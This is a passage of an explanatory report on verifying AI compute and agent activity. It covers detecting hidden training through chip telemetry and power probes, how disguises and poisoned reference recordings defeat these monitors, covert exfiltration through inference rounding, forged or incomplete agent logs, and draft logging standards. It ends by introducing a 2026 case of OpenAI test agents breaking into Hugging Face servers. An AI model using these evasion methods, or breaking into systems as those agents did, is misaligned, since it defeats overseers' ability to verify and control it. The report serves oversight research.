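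Nuclear accounting also depends on inspectors knowing where to look. Baker reports that the older inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. The later, strengthened system has had no known major failure. A compute register has the same limit as the older system, because even perfect accounts of registered chips would provide no information about unregistered ones.

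In some ways compute is easier to account for than plutonium, which can get stuck in pipes. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them exactly and multiply by the hours in a year to get the total chip-hours available. Errors arise when the verifier has to decide what the chips did in those hours.

The comparison also fails here because diverted plutonium still exists and leaves traces that its owner can't easily control. Inspectors can weigh what remains and date a sample years after the event. Used computing time leaves no stock to weigh. Its product is a file, which the operator can copy to a memory device or delete, and the snapshots exist only if the chips were already recording them. A verifier who arrives late can count every chip but can't reconstruct what the chips did the previous year. A claim that an operator has never trained a model above 10^26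 FLOP is therefore much harder to verify than a claim about the time since its chips began keeping records.

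## Can measurements outside the chips check what operators declare?

Snapshots and transcripts come from the operator's own chips and files, but a verifier could also install its own sensors. Working chips draw current, and their results leave the building over cables, so a meter on the power supply or a device on the network can produce a record that the operator didn't write. Like the mail gateway in the example of the March emails, such a sensor provides a second record, which the verifier can compare with the entries in a register of workloads.

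Researchers tested this idea several times in 2026. They were much more successful at identifying what kind of work a chip was doing than at measuring how much.

### Recognising training

During inference, a chip passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights. The speed of this step depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly. This cycle repeats throughout training.

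*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looked for such patterns in telemetry, a chip's own readings of its power draw, temperature, memory use and so on. These readings come from inside the chip, but they are a useful baseline because Nvidia's chips already provide them and collecting them doesn't slow the work. The study recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. The runs included training, inference and other computing such as video rendering and scientific simulation.

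They then trained a classifier to label each stretch of readings as training or something else. On runs outside its training data, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. It was also more than 99% accurate on chip models left out of its training data.

To test the classifier against a dishonest operator, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training runs and then retrained the classifier on them, in each of five rounds. When they left one kind of disguise at a time out of the classifier's training, it still detected an average of 95.2% of the runs disguised that way. The average fell to 92.2% when they included disguises designed with full knowledge of how the classifier worked, and detection ranged from 43% to 87% for those disguises alone. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every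 run that used that disguise.

The worst results all came from training on a single chip. When training ran on several chips, up to eight, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised. This is encouraging because a frontier run needs thousands of chips.

False alarms are a bigger problem at that scale. At a site where 100,000 chips only serve users, a 3% error rate would make about 3,000 of them look as if they were training at any moment. A verifier could demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more real training. It would probably do better to ignore isolated flags and look for large groups of chips that keep being flagged for days.

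Telemetry also has to reach the verifier unaltered. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't tamper with the readings, replace them in transit, or modify the monitoring software. Preventing the chips' owner from doing any of this would take secure hardware that isn't available yet. A cloud company checking on a customer is in a better position, because the company controls the machines and the customer controls only the programs.

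### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the cables supplying one Nvidia H200 and recorded changes in the current about ten million times a second, without using the chip's own readings. They made 930 ordinary recordings of five seconds each, covering 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip.

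Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Keeping only one in 256 of the probe's readings hardly affected the result, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. After learning from the other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a second test, for the weight update, raised the fourth kind's detection rate to at least 98%. They set this test to raise no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it could still raise some at another site.

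The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to finish the same run. This helps compute accounting, because a bigger hidden run leaves more chip-hours unaccounted for.

The probe's drawback is that someone has to install it beside the chip and guard it. A verifier could do this for a random sample of chips, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

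### Comparing a chip with its own declaration

Both classifiers depend on examples of training runs, and a verifier can't collect examples of every way to disguise one. Kimpson tested a check that uses examples of declared work instead. The verifier records the current while the chip does each kind of declared work, later compares the live current with those recordings, and treats anything that doesn't match as undeclared.

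The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson divided the recorded current into five-second stretches and fitted a statistical model to score how much each stretch differed from the declared work. He set the alarm threshold at the score that only 5% of stretches exceeded in a second set of recordings of declared work. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five successive stretches exceeded the threshold. A new stretch began every second, so an alarm could start before a full five seconds of training had passed.

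On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median detection delay was 3 seconds, which Kimpson calculated without the 47 episodes where an alarm was already on when the training began.

There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip ran inference for only about half an hour of that time. That is too little data to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from zero to six an hour for each chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, the higher rate would mean 600,000 false alarms an hour.

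An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm was on almost all the time while the chip did ordinary, undeclared non-AI work, and the score couldn't distinguish this from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and might have an innocent explanation. The check therefore works well alongside a register of workloads. If the law requires an entry for every kind of work, undeclared work is already a breach, and the verifier doesn't have to prove it was training.

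### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on reference recordings of declared work. One part of these recordings defines normal work, and the other sets the alarm threshold.

If the inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle, the monitor will flag idling as abnormal. In Kimpson's test, a reference that contained only text generation kept the monitor in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and make the missing recording.

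Suppose the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record. With a clean reference, the threshold was 0.629, and training scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold is set so that at most 5% of the recordings used to set it exceed it. If 5% of those recordings are really training, the threshold rises into the range of the training scores. Kimpson found that adding 18 stretches of training to 340 clean ones was enough to make the monitor miss the best-hidden run completely. The higher threshold also produces fewer false alarms, so the monitor seems to be working well. Training in the other part of the reference had a similar effect, because the monitor's model learned to treat training as normal.

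An incomplete reference can also fail silently. When Kimpson left idling out of the first part but kept it in the second, the scores for this unfamiliar activity raised the threshold to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

A verifier can protect itself by controlling the chip while it makes the recordings. It should make them over several days, since a monitor using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. It also needs to run known training from time to time to check that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor with the threshold of 0.786, which flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It didn't expose the monitor with the corrupted threshold, which flagged more than 99% of openly run training but missed the best-hidden run. The test training therefore has to resemble declared work about as closely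 as hidden training would.

Classifiers have a related weakness, which is that they may be unreliable when moved to a new site. Kimpson used Gargiulo and Kulp's method to train two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, then applied them to the new recordings. One missed the best-hidden run. The other, whose training data included disguises, caught it but labelled all of the honest prompt-reading as training. Kimpson's versions were less accurate than the originals even on the original data, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two approaches.

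### One meter for a whole site

A probe for every chip would be expensive at a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on the site's power supply could reveal. In a large training run, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference has no such common rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

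The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when one slow chip delays the rest, so a search for a fixed frequency soon fails. The researchers used a sonar method that follows a signal as its frequency changes. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

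They also simulated eight kinds of disguise. Seven of them hid training in at most 24% of the five-minute windows, while the strongest form of the eighth hid it in 73%. But over a day of monitoring, the method caught 87% of the runs that used this strongest form, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

For almost all of the runs that escaped detection, the evidence wasn't growing over time, so this test would probably never have flagged them, even though a training run lasts for weeks. A low detection rate per window becomes a high rate per run only if each window adds some evidence.

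However, an operator using this disguise in a small training experiment needed 93% more computing to reach the same model quality. With that increase, a hidden run that would normally take 8% of a site's chip-hours in a year would take about 15%. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a frontier model, because the experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters.

Large batches of inference may also produce the rhythm that the meter detects, and so can the circuits that manage a chip's power. Many sites will also have permission to do some small-scale training. At those sites, the verifier could learn from a detection that training was going on, but not whether it was the permitted run or a larger one.

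### How much computing can hide in a power reading?

To check a limit on FLOP, a verifier needs to know how much work the chips did. Energy use could indicate this, since every operation uses some energy, but the amount per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports between 0.8 and 19.5 joules per trillion operations on one Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. Most of this range comes from the number format, since longer numbers take more energy to multiply. The values of the numbers also affect energy use.

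Suppose the operator declares 100 trillion operations in a 16-bit format, and the verifier has confirmed the format. On the A100, this work could take anywhere from 110 to 219 joules, so the verifier has to accept a reading of 219. If the work took only 110, the operator could have used the other 109 joules for hidden operations. The operations that took the least energy in the researchers' measurements used about 0.51 joules per trillion, so 109 joules would be enough for more than 200 trillion of them.

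The researchers call the largest hidden amount β and express it as a share of what the chip could do at its rated speed in the declared format. Energy sets one limit on it:

energy limit = *h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) ÷ *r*_hidden + Δ*P* ÷ (*r*_hidden × *F*)

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The highest and lowest energy per declared operation are *r*_high and *r*_low, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. Δ*P* is the uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything except calculation, and *F* is its rated speed. The first term generalizes the example above. The second covers energy that the verifier might wrongly attribute to overhead.

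Hidden work also needs time on the chip:

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

*γ* is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. *β* is the smaller of the two limits, at whichever *h* suits the operator best. More declared work gives more cover for hidden energy use but leaves less time for hidden work, so the worst case occurs at an intermediate amount of declared work.

On the A100, the worst case came at *h* = 0.42. The first term of the energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.90. The overhead term adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16, because an A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is why β can exceed 1. Even if the declared format is confirmed, a power reading alone can't rule out that the hidden operations outnumber those the chip could perform doing only 16-bit work.

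The 1.16 figure is a pessimistic upper bound, since no single schedule may be able to combine all the assumptions that favour the operator. The researchers therefore tried hiding real work. On a second A100, they ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and the other containing hidden operations. In the largest case, the hidden work took up 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too high for checking a training limit.

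More information lowers the ceiling. The table shows the effect of each addition and what the new ceiling would mean for a site with 100,000 A100s over a year. The conversion assumes that the ceiling for one chip holds for all of them at once, and that each chip is rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives the site a capacity of about 9.8 × 10^26 operations a year.

| What the verifier knows, each row adding to the last | β | Hidden operations it can't exclude in a year |
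|---|---|---|
| Energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those measured in one real model layer | 0.071 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| The chip stayed warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | 5.8 × 10^25 |

Even with the most help, then, the verifier couldn't rule out 5.8 × 10^25 hidden operations a year, almost six times the EU threshold. At that rate, a hidden run could reach 10^26 operations in 21 months. If the same share applied to H100s, which are about three times as fast, the site could hide 1.9 × 10^26 operations in a year.

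These conversions are rough. Kimpson and colleagues give the bound only for a single chip, and an operator could divide declared work among its chips in whatever way best hid undeclared work. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. A meter on the power feed would include losses from cooling and power conversion, which would add uncertainty and raise β. On the other hand, the bound counts raw operations at the energy per operation of an 8-bit format. Frontier training normally uses 16-bit formats, so the same energy would probably support less of it.

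The conditions for 0.059 are also hard to meet. The third row of the table is an assumption about the operator that the verifier can't check from the power reading. It is based on a single layer from one model, measured in two configurations. The second row requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the chip did the declared work. No method for establishing that speed is ready to use, and without one, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. Power readings therefore can't replace compute accounting, but they could support it by showing that chips declared idle were idle or by catching a large gap between declared work and energy use.

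### Fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves

A hidden training run is of limited use if its product can never leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues start from this point. Their fingerprinting device would sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device cleans up each packet of data. It overwrites fields that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate jointly so that neither can choose them. It then sends packets on at fixed times.
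2. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator an identical copy of this signal, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaking out.
3. The operator stores the contents for as long as the agreement requires.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the operator delivers the data that matches them to a secure facility.
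5. The facility repeats the declared work on the recorded inputs and compares the results with the recorded outputs.

If the operator sent out the weights of an undeclared model and called them answers to users' questions, that batch would fail a challenge, because the declared model wouldn't produce those answers.

The same record might help check the claim that a model was "deployed only with its safeguards on". If the hashes cover every request and response, the facility could rerun a random sample of requests with the filters on and check whether the responses match. This would work only for deployments behind the device, and a sample could miss some violations.

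The design still leaves a large gap because rounding differences make repeated AI work inexact. The facility has to accept small deviations between the original output and the repeated one, and an operator could use them to carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The best remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software for this, reportedly with little loss of speed.

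The researchers leave several tasks to others. The verifier would need guards, searches or sensors to stop data from leaving the site on a memory device, by radio or over an unlisted cable. It would also need the secure facility and a reliable way of repeating the work, and someone would have to decide whether the confirmed work was allowed. The device doesn't limit hidden incoming messages or stop the chips from doing undeclared work whose results stay inside. A very short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, could probably still get out. Additional taps on the cables between chips, which the researchers are studying separately, might detect work that stays inside.

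Nobody has built the device yet. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Similar equipment for cleaning traffic already runs at that speed, so Cankaya and colleagues expect a few engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

### From one chip to a working data centre

These tests haven't covered a full-scale site. The current and energy experiments measured one chip at a time, and the largest telemetry test used a server with eight. Researchers have had to simulate readings for a whole data centre because operators don't share theirs. Kimpson and colleagues plan to place an external meter on a real multi-chip training run but don't yet have the hardware. Until someone does this, it will remain unclear how much of the signal survives the transformers, power supplies and cooling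 systems between the chips and the meter.

The declared work was also much simpler than a real company's. Kimpson's signature test used a single model with 168 million parameters. A commercial site may run dozens of models, change them every few weeks and share its chips among many customers, and each kind of work would need its own reference recordings. No one has measured how the effort of making these recordings, or the number of false alarms, grows as more kinds of work are declared. The site-wide simulation mixed one large job with eight small ones, but it used an invented power pattern for inference that hasn't been compared with a real one.

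Monitoring has been tested least against operators that adapt to it. Only Rahman and Tajdari ran repeated rounds in which the operator and the verifier responded to each other, and they played both sides themselves. Kimpson's disguises didn't change in response to the monitor and didn't include the kind that had reduced detection most in the two earlier studies. A state with its own chip engineers could spend years looking for an untried disguise. Using several kinds of sensor at once may be the verifier's best protection, since a disguise that works against one may show up on another, but none of these experiments tested a combination against an operator trying to defeat it.

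## Can an agent's log prove what the agent did?

To find out whether an agent emailed a journalist, a verifier usually has to start with the log that the agent's harness wrote. A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but not that the agent sent an email.

### How a log comes about

At each step, the harness sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far, then carries out any tool calls in the reply. It also saves a record, such as a chat transcript or a database of events.

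Every reply and tool call passes through the harness, so the harness could record them all, but what it keeps depends on how its developers wrote it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules throughout or found a way around the check.

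A log can also record an action but omit the details needed to check it against a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a log of a million emails can't be used to check a rule about recipients if it doesn't record who received them.

Some events never reach the harness. When an agent runs a script, the harness receives only what the script prints. If the script contacts ten websites without printing anything, the harness cannot record those contacts.

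In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found omissions in the logs of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three at once, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call, then saves a record that contains neither the reply nor the refusal. The record looks complete, and everything in it is true. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the record omitted tool calls that the harness had refused for this reason or for an invalid argument.

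The refused calls never ran, so these gaps hide only what the agent attempted. They would still matter to an investigator who wanted to know whether an agent had tried to break a rule. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 untampered records from five harnesses were misleading, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### What hash chains, signatures and timestamps protect

A common answer to doubts about logs is to seal them, for example with a hash chain. But an operator that holds the only copy of the chain can still hide a change by recalculating the hashes from that point on, so someone else has to keep a recent hash.

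Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also combines the fingerprints of the entries in each batch in pairs, repeating this with the results until one fingerprint remains. An operator can then prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by supplying the entry and seven other fingerprints. This lets a regulator check three entries out of a thousand without reading the rest.

A digital signature is a code that the signer calculates from a log entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the entry and that the entry hasn't changed since. But a signature doesn't show whether the entry is true, because the key's owner can just as easily sign a false one.

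To get an outside timestamp, the operator sends an entry's fingerprint to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the entry existed by then, so nobody could have written it later and backdated it, but it doesn't prove when the recorded event happened. Timestamps are most useful for approvals. If the approval of the 4 March email had an outside timestamp from before the delivery time in the mail gateway's log, the firm couldn't have invented the approval after the email was delivered.

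All three methods protect the integrity of existing log entries, but they don't establish accuracy, completeness or compliance, because they don't check what the entries contain or whether any are missing. A signature alone can't prove that a log matches what the agent did. Slides presented at the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards) nevertheless described a format for signed agent logs as providing "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

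Dai and colleagues tested this directly in the 28-run experiment that Zhao cites. They added a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

They also examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that the framework itself wrote and only added to, and the other thirteen didn't have even that. AI models reached these verdicts by reading the source code and citing the relevant lines. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators rechecked other properties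 of the frameworks but not this one, so the finding depends on the two models. It also doesn't cover products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

### Can a careful reader spot a false log?

Even if a seal can't show that a log is true, an expert might still notice something wrong with it. Dai and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. Five harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks, eight modelled on real failures at companies and six from a standard set of software bugs. Three AI models and a panel of people then read the logs and answered questions about them.

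With the log, the AI readers correctly named the fault in the program in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. Ordinary logs are therefore useful for finding out what went wrong when nobody has a reason to falsify them.

The readers did much worse when something had been falsified. The researchers took 115 logs and made one change to a copy of each, removing, rewriting or adding a single item. They then asked whether each log was altered:

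| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

If 1% of 10,000 logs in a register were false, Sonnet 5, at its measured rates, would flag 49 of the 100 false logs and about 495 genuine ones, so only about one in eleven flagged logs would be false. These rates are for careful forgeries, which the researchers had refined until a strong AI model, shown the original and altered versions side by side, could no longer tell which was altered. Clumsy forgeries are presumably easier to detect.

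Omissions were the hardest to detect. Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest logs, so neither model could tell logs with omissions from honest ones. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs with invented sentences, while DeepSeek flagged 11, the same number as for honest logs.

The AI readers also overestimated the strength of their evidence. For each passage they quoted to support an answer, they had to state whether it rested on anything besides the agent's own words. The share of quotations they said had such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check found. An investigator who asks an AI model to review a log therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own account of how well supported its conclusions are.

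### A second ledger

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record that the harness can't write to. A harness can do almost nothing useful without calling a model and acting on the computer around it, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points. One logged every request to the model and its reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. In the strictest test, the harness could reach the outside world only through the recorder that logged model calls.

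A simple program then compares the harness's log with this ledger. The harness left out anything that appears only in the ledger, and invented or changed anything that appears only in the log. Each log format needs its own rule of 15 to 26 lines for dividing the log into items, and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. A program has to make the comparison because giving the AI readers the ledger hardly improved their diagnoses.

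The researchers tested the comparison on several sets of logs. The false alarms in the last column come from the search for invented or changed items.

| Logs tested | False logs detected | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified by aider as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| First model's runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| Second model's runs, each log read on its own | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after the researchers added exemptions |
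| Third model's runs, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The fourth row is the best evidence, since the researchers committed to every rule before the logs existed. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84 honest logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. The third row is weaker evidence because the false alarms fell from 37 to 1 only after the researchers had read the logs and extended the exemptions.

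The fixed rules produced no false alarms in 140 honest logs, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2%. At 2%, a register that received a million logs a year would still produce 20,000 false alarms.

They also gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false items that the comparison would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 where it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, because the program checked only whether the sentence had occurred at some point. For example, an agent's early report that its tests had passed could reappear after a later failure. The researchers changed one line of the program so that each ledger item could match only one log item. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

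A harder case is a harness that gives its own model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers had software change any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The false result appeared in both the log and the recorded model traffic, so the two matched. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure. This revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

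The ledger is incomplete because the harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model. For that result, the ledger contains only the program's return code, not its full output. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes. The test runs lasted at most seven minutes, whereas commercial agents may work for days.

The method assumes an honest operator, which is its most important limit for a register. A company that runs both the agent and the ledger can falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore looked for a copy that the operator couldn't change. They retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the third model's runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. They did this with only one provider. They concede that without such a copy, the ledger shows only that the operator's records are consistent with each other.

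### Is better logging practical?

Better logging adds too little delay to be a good reason to avoid it. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis compares the call with a policy, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply, so users would hardly notice. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

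Aegis checks each call before it runs and records the decision, so its records also include blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues give signed records the highest of their four grades for integrity because outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system. The aider experiment shows that this verification may prove little. If the operator runs Aegis and holds its key, a valid signature proves only that the operator issued the record.

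Nian and colleagues also cite a scan that found 617 security problems in six open-source agent projects, including SWE-agent. It classed 269 of these as critical, and 64% involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it. They argue that such systems are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, since an attacker who can run commands through an agent might also be able to edit its log. But the scan didn't measure how complete or accurate any log was, and only 134 of its findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category.

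### Who writes the record in the draft standards?

Several authors submitted formats for agent logs to the IETF in 2026. These are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless renewed, so none is a standard yet. Most use signatures and a log that nobody can edit without detection, but they differ much more over who writes the entries.

*Agent Audit Trail*, a draft by Sharif (2026), lets an agent write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels, which depend on how well the agent can prove its identity. From the third level up, the draft recommends, but doesn't require, that a separate component such as a gateway write the log. It also recommends that each log declare whether the agent or a separate component writes it. For high-risk systems, software must also record the decision to allow an action before the action changes anything outside the agent, and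 record the result afterwards. If an entry authorises a payment but has no matching result, an auditor would know to investigate that payment.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator writes and signs the log entries and an independent custodian keeps them. The custodian checks that the numbering has no gaps and returns a receipt for each entry. Emirdag argues that a missing number would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the actions. That is true only if the action received a number before it was suppressed.

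The custodian also rejects entries that the operator captured more than five minutes before submitting them. This leaves little time to alter an entry, but the operator supplies the capture time, so it could record an action late and give a false time. Emirdag acknowledges that the scheme fails if the operator and the custodian collude.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closest to the remedy in *Hearsay*. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, with a shared identifier that lets an auditor match them. The service records the request it received rather than the agent's account of it, so if an agent books a flight and leaves this out of its log, the booking still appears in the airline's records. The draft doesn't solve the problem of a service refusing to keep records or of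 all the parties colluding.

Hood (2026) describes a log signed by the platform that issued the agent's identity, and claims that an agent therefore can't omit its own records. But the log covers only events affecting the identity, such as its creation or revocation, and not the agent's emails or payments. In another IETF draft, a component that enforces the agent's permissions also keeps the log.

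| Draft | Who writes the entries | What happens if the agent doesn't log an action |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif, low trust levels | The agent | The action stays hidden |
| Sharif, higher trust levels | Preferably a separate component | It appears if it passed through that component |
| Emirdag | The operator | It stays hidden unless an outside system recorded it |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | User, agent and outside service | It appears in the service's records, if the service keeps them |
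| Hood | The platform that issued the identity | It stays hidden, because the log doesn't cover actions |

A regulator should prefer Kuehlewind and Birkholz's design for actions that reach other organisations, but it is the hardest of these designs to introduce because every service that agents use would have to adopt it. Emirdag's scheme needs only the operator and a custodian, and could still help settle disputes about entries that the operator did file.

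### What an agent identity adds

An agent identity is a name or number, usually tied to a secret key, that the agent presents when it contacts another system. Without one, the other system may record only the owner's account, a problem that Estonia's plan for agent codes was meant to address.

The drafts also record who gave the agent its authority. In Emirdag's scheme, the lowest level of identity consists of names for the agent and the operator and a signature from a registered key. The next level adds proof of the agent's permissions at the time. The highest adds at least one credential that traces the agent's authority to a person or organisation.

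Recording whom an agent acted for matters most when agents delegate. Suppose Alvarez asks an agent to organise a conference, and that agent asks a second agent to email the speakers. Under the draft by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, each agent adds itself to a list that starts with Alvarez, and no agent may remove or reorder the earlier names. The mail service can then record that the second agent acted for the first, which acted for Alvarez. Current systems often can't do this. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, for example, records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

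An identity shows who is responsible for the recorded actions, but not whether the record is complete. An operator could run the same agent under a second, unregistered identity, or let it use a person's login. In Emirdag's scheme, each identity has its own numbered log, so the registered identity's log would have no gaps and the custodian wouldn't know the other identity existed.

Identities can still help a verifier find omissions in an operator's log. If an agent uses the same identifier at a bank, an airline and a mail service, an authority can ask each of them for every entry under that identifier and compare the entries with the log. This would work better if services refused to deal with agents that had no registered identity, although services would first have to recognise that they were dealing with an agent.

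The same identifier would let companies track a person's activity across services. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier at each service, or encrypting a shared one so that only auditors can read it. Encryption suits a register better, because the authority could still search for all of an agent's actions.

### Where is there a second writer?

Banks and brokers are probably the best parties to keep a second record of an agent's actions. They keep accounts for their own purposes, the law requires many of them to preserve their records, and they have no obvious reason to hide a client's payment. Emirdag notes that American rules require brokers to keep records for three or six years. His format also has a field for outside references, such as payment numbers, which an auditor can look up at the bank. The operator may leave this field empty, so the auditor should also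 check the bank's list for payments missing from the agent's log.

Mail gateway logs are less reliable evidence because many firms run their own gateways, which are independent of the agent's harness but not of the firm whose claim the verifier is testing. Logs from a gateway run by an outside mail company are better evidence. The recipients' mail systems are also independent, but each has only the messages sent to it, and the verifier would have to know which recipients to ask.

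A verifier also needs an independent record of approvals to support the claim that a person approves every external email. Few outside parties have a reason to keep one, so the law might have to require it. For example, a firm could send each approval to a custodian before the email goes out. The verifier could then compare the custodian's list with the mail company's.

Model providers have records of almost everything an agent does, because an agent normally calls the model after each step. These records contain the actions the model requested and the results the harness reported. They don't show whether those results were true, as the experiment with the deceived model demonstrated. They also contain much private information about the provider's customers, so an authority would need rules about when it could ask for them.

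This source is unavailable when the provider is also the operator. A developer that runs its own agents on its own models in its own data centre may control the harness log, the model traffic and the record of running programs. An outside body could operate a ledger like the one in *Hearsay* within the company, but it would need to control the machines that hold the ledger and be confident that no agents were running elsewhere.

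When an agent runs an open-weight model on a private computer, its owner may be the only one who keeps a log of its actions. The owner can run the model without an outside provider, and changes to local files may leave no trace anywhere else. If the agent sends an email or makes a payment, a service will record that, but perhaps only as the action of an ordinary customer. An authority could use such records to detect some of the agent's actions, but not to show that the agent did nothing else.

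## What did records show when AI agents entered real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face's logs showed the attack but not who was behind it. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't yet know the agents had attacked anyone. Both companies later published accounts, and outside researchers read much of the evidence, so the case shows fairly clearly what records of agents' actions can and can't do.

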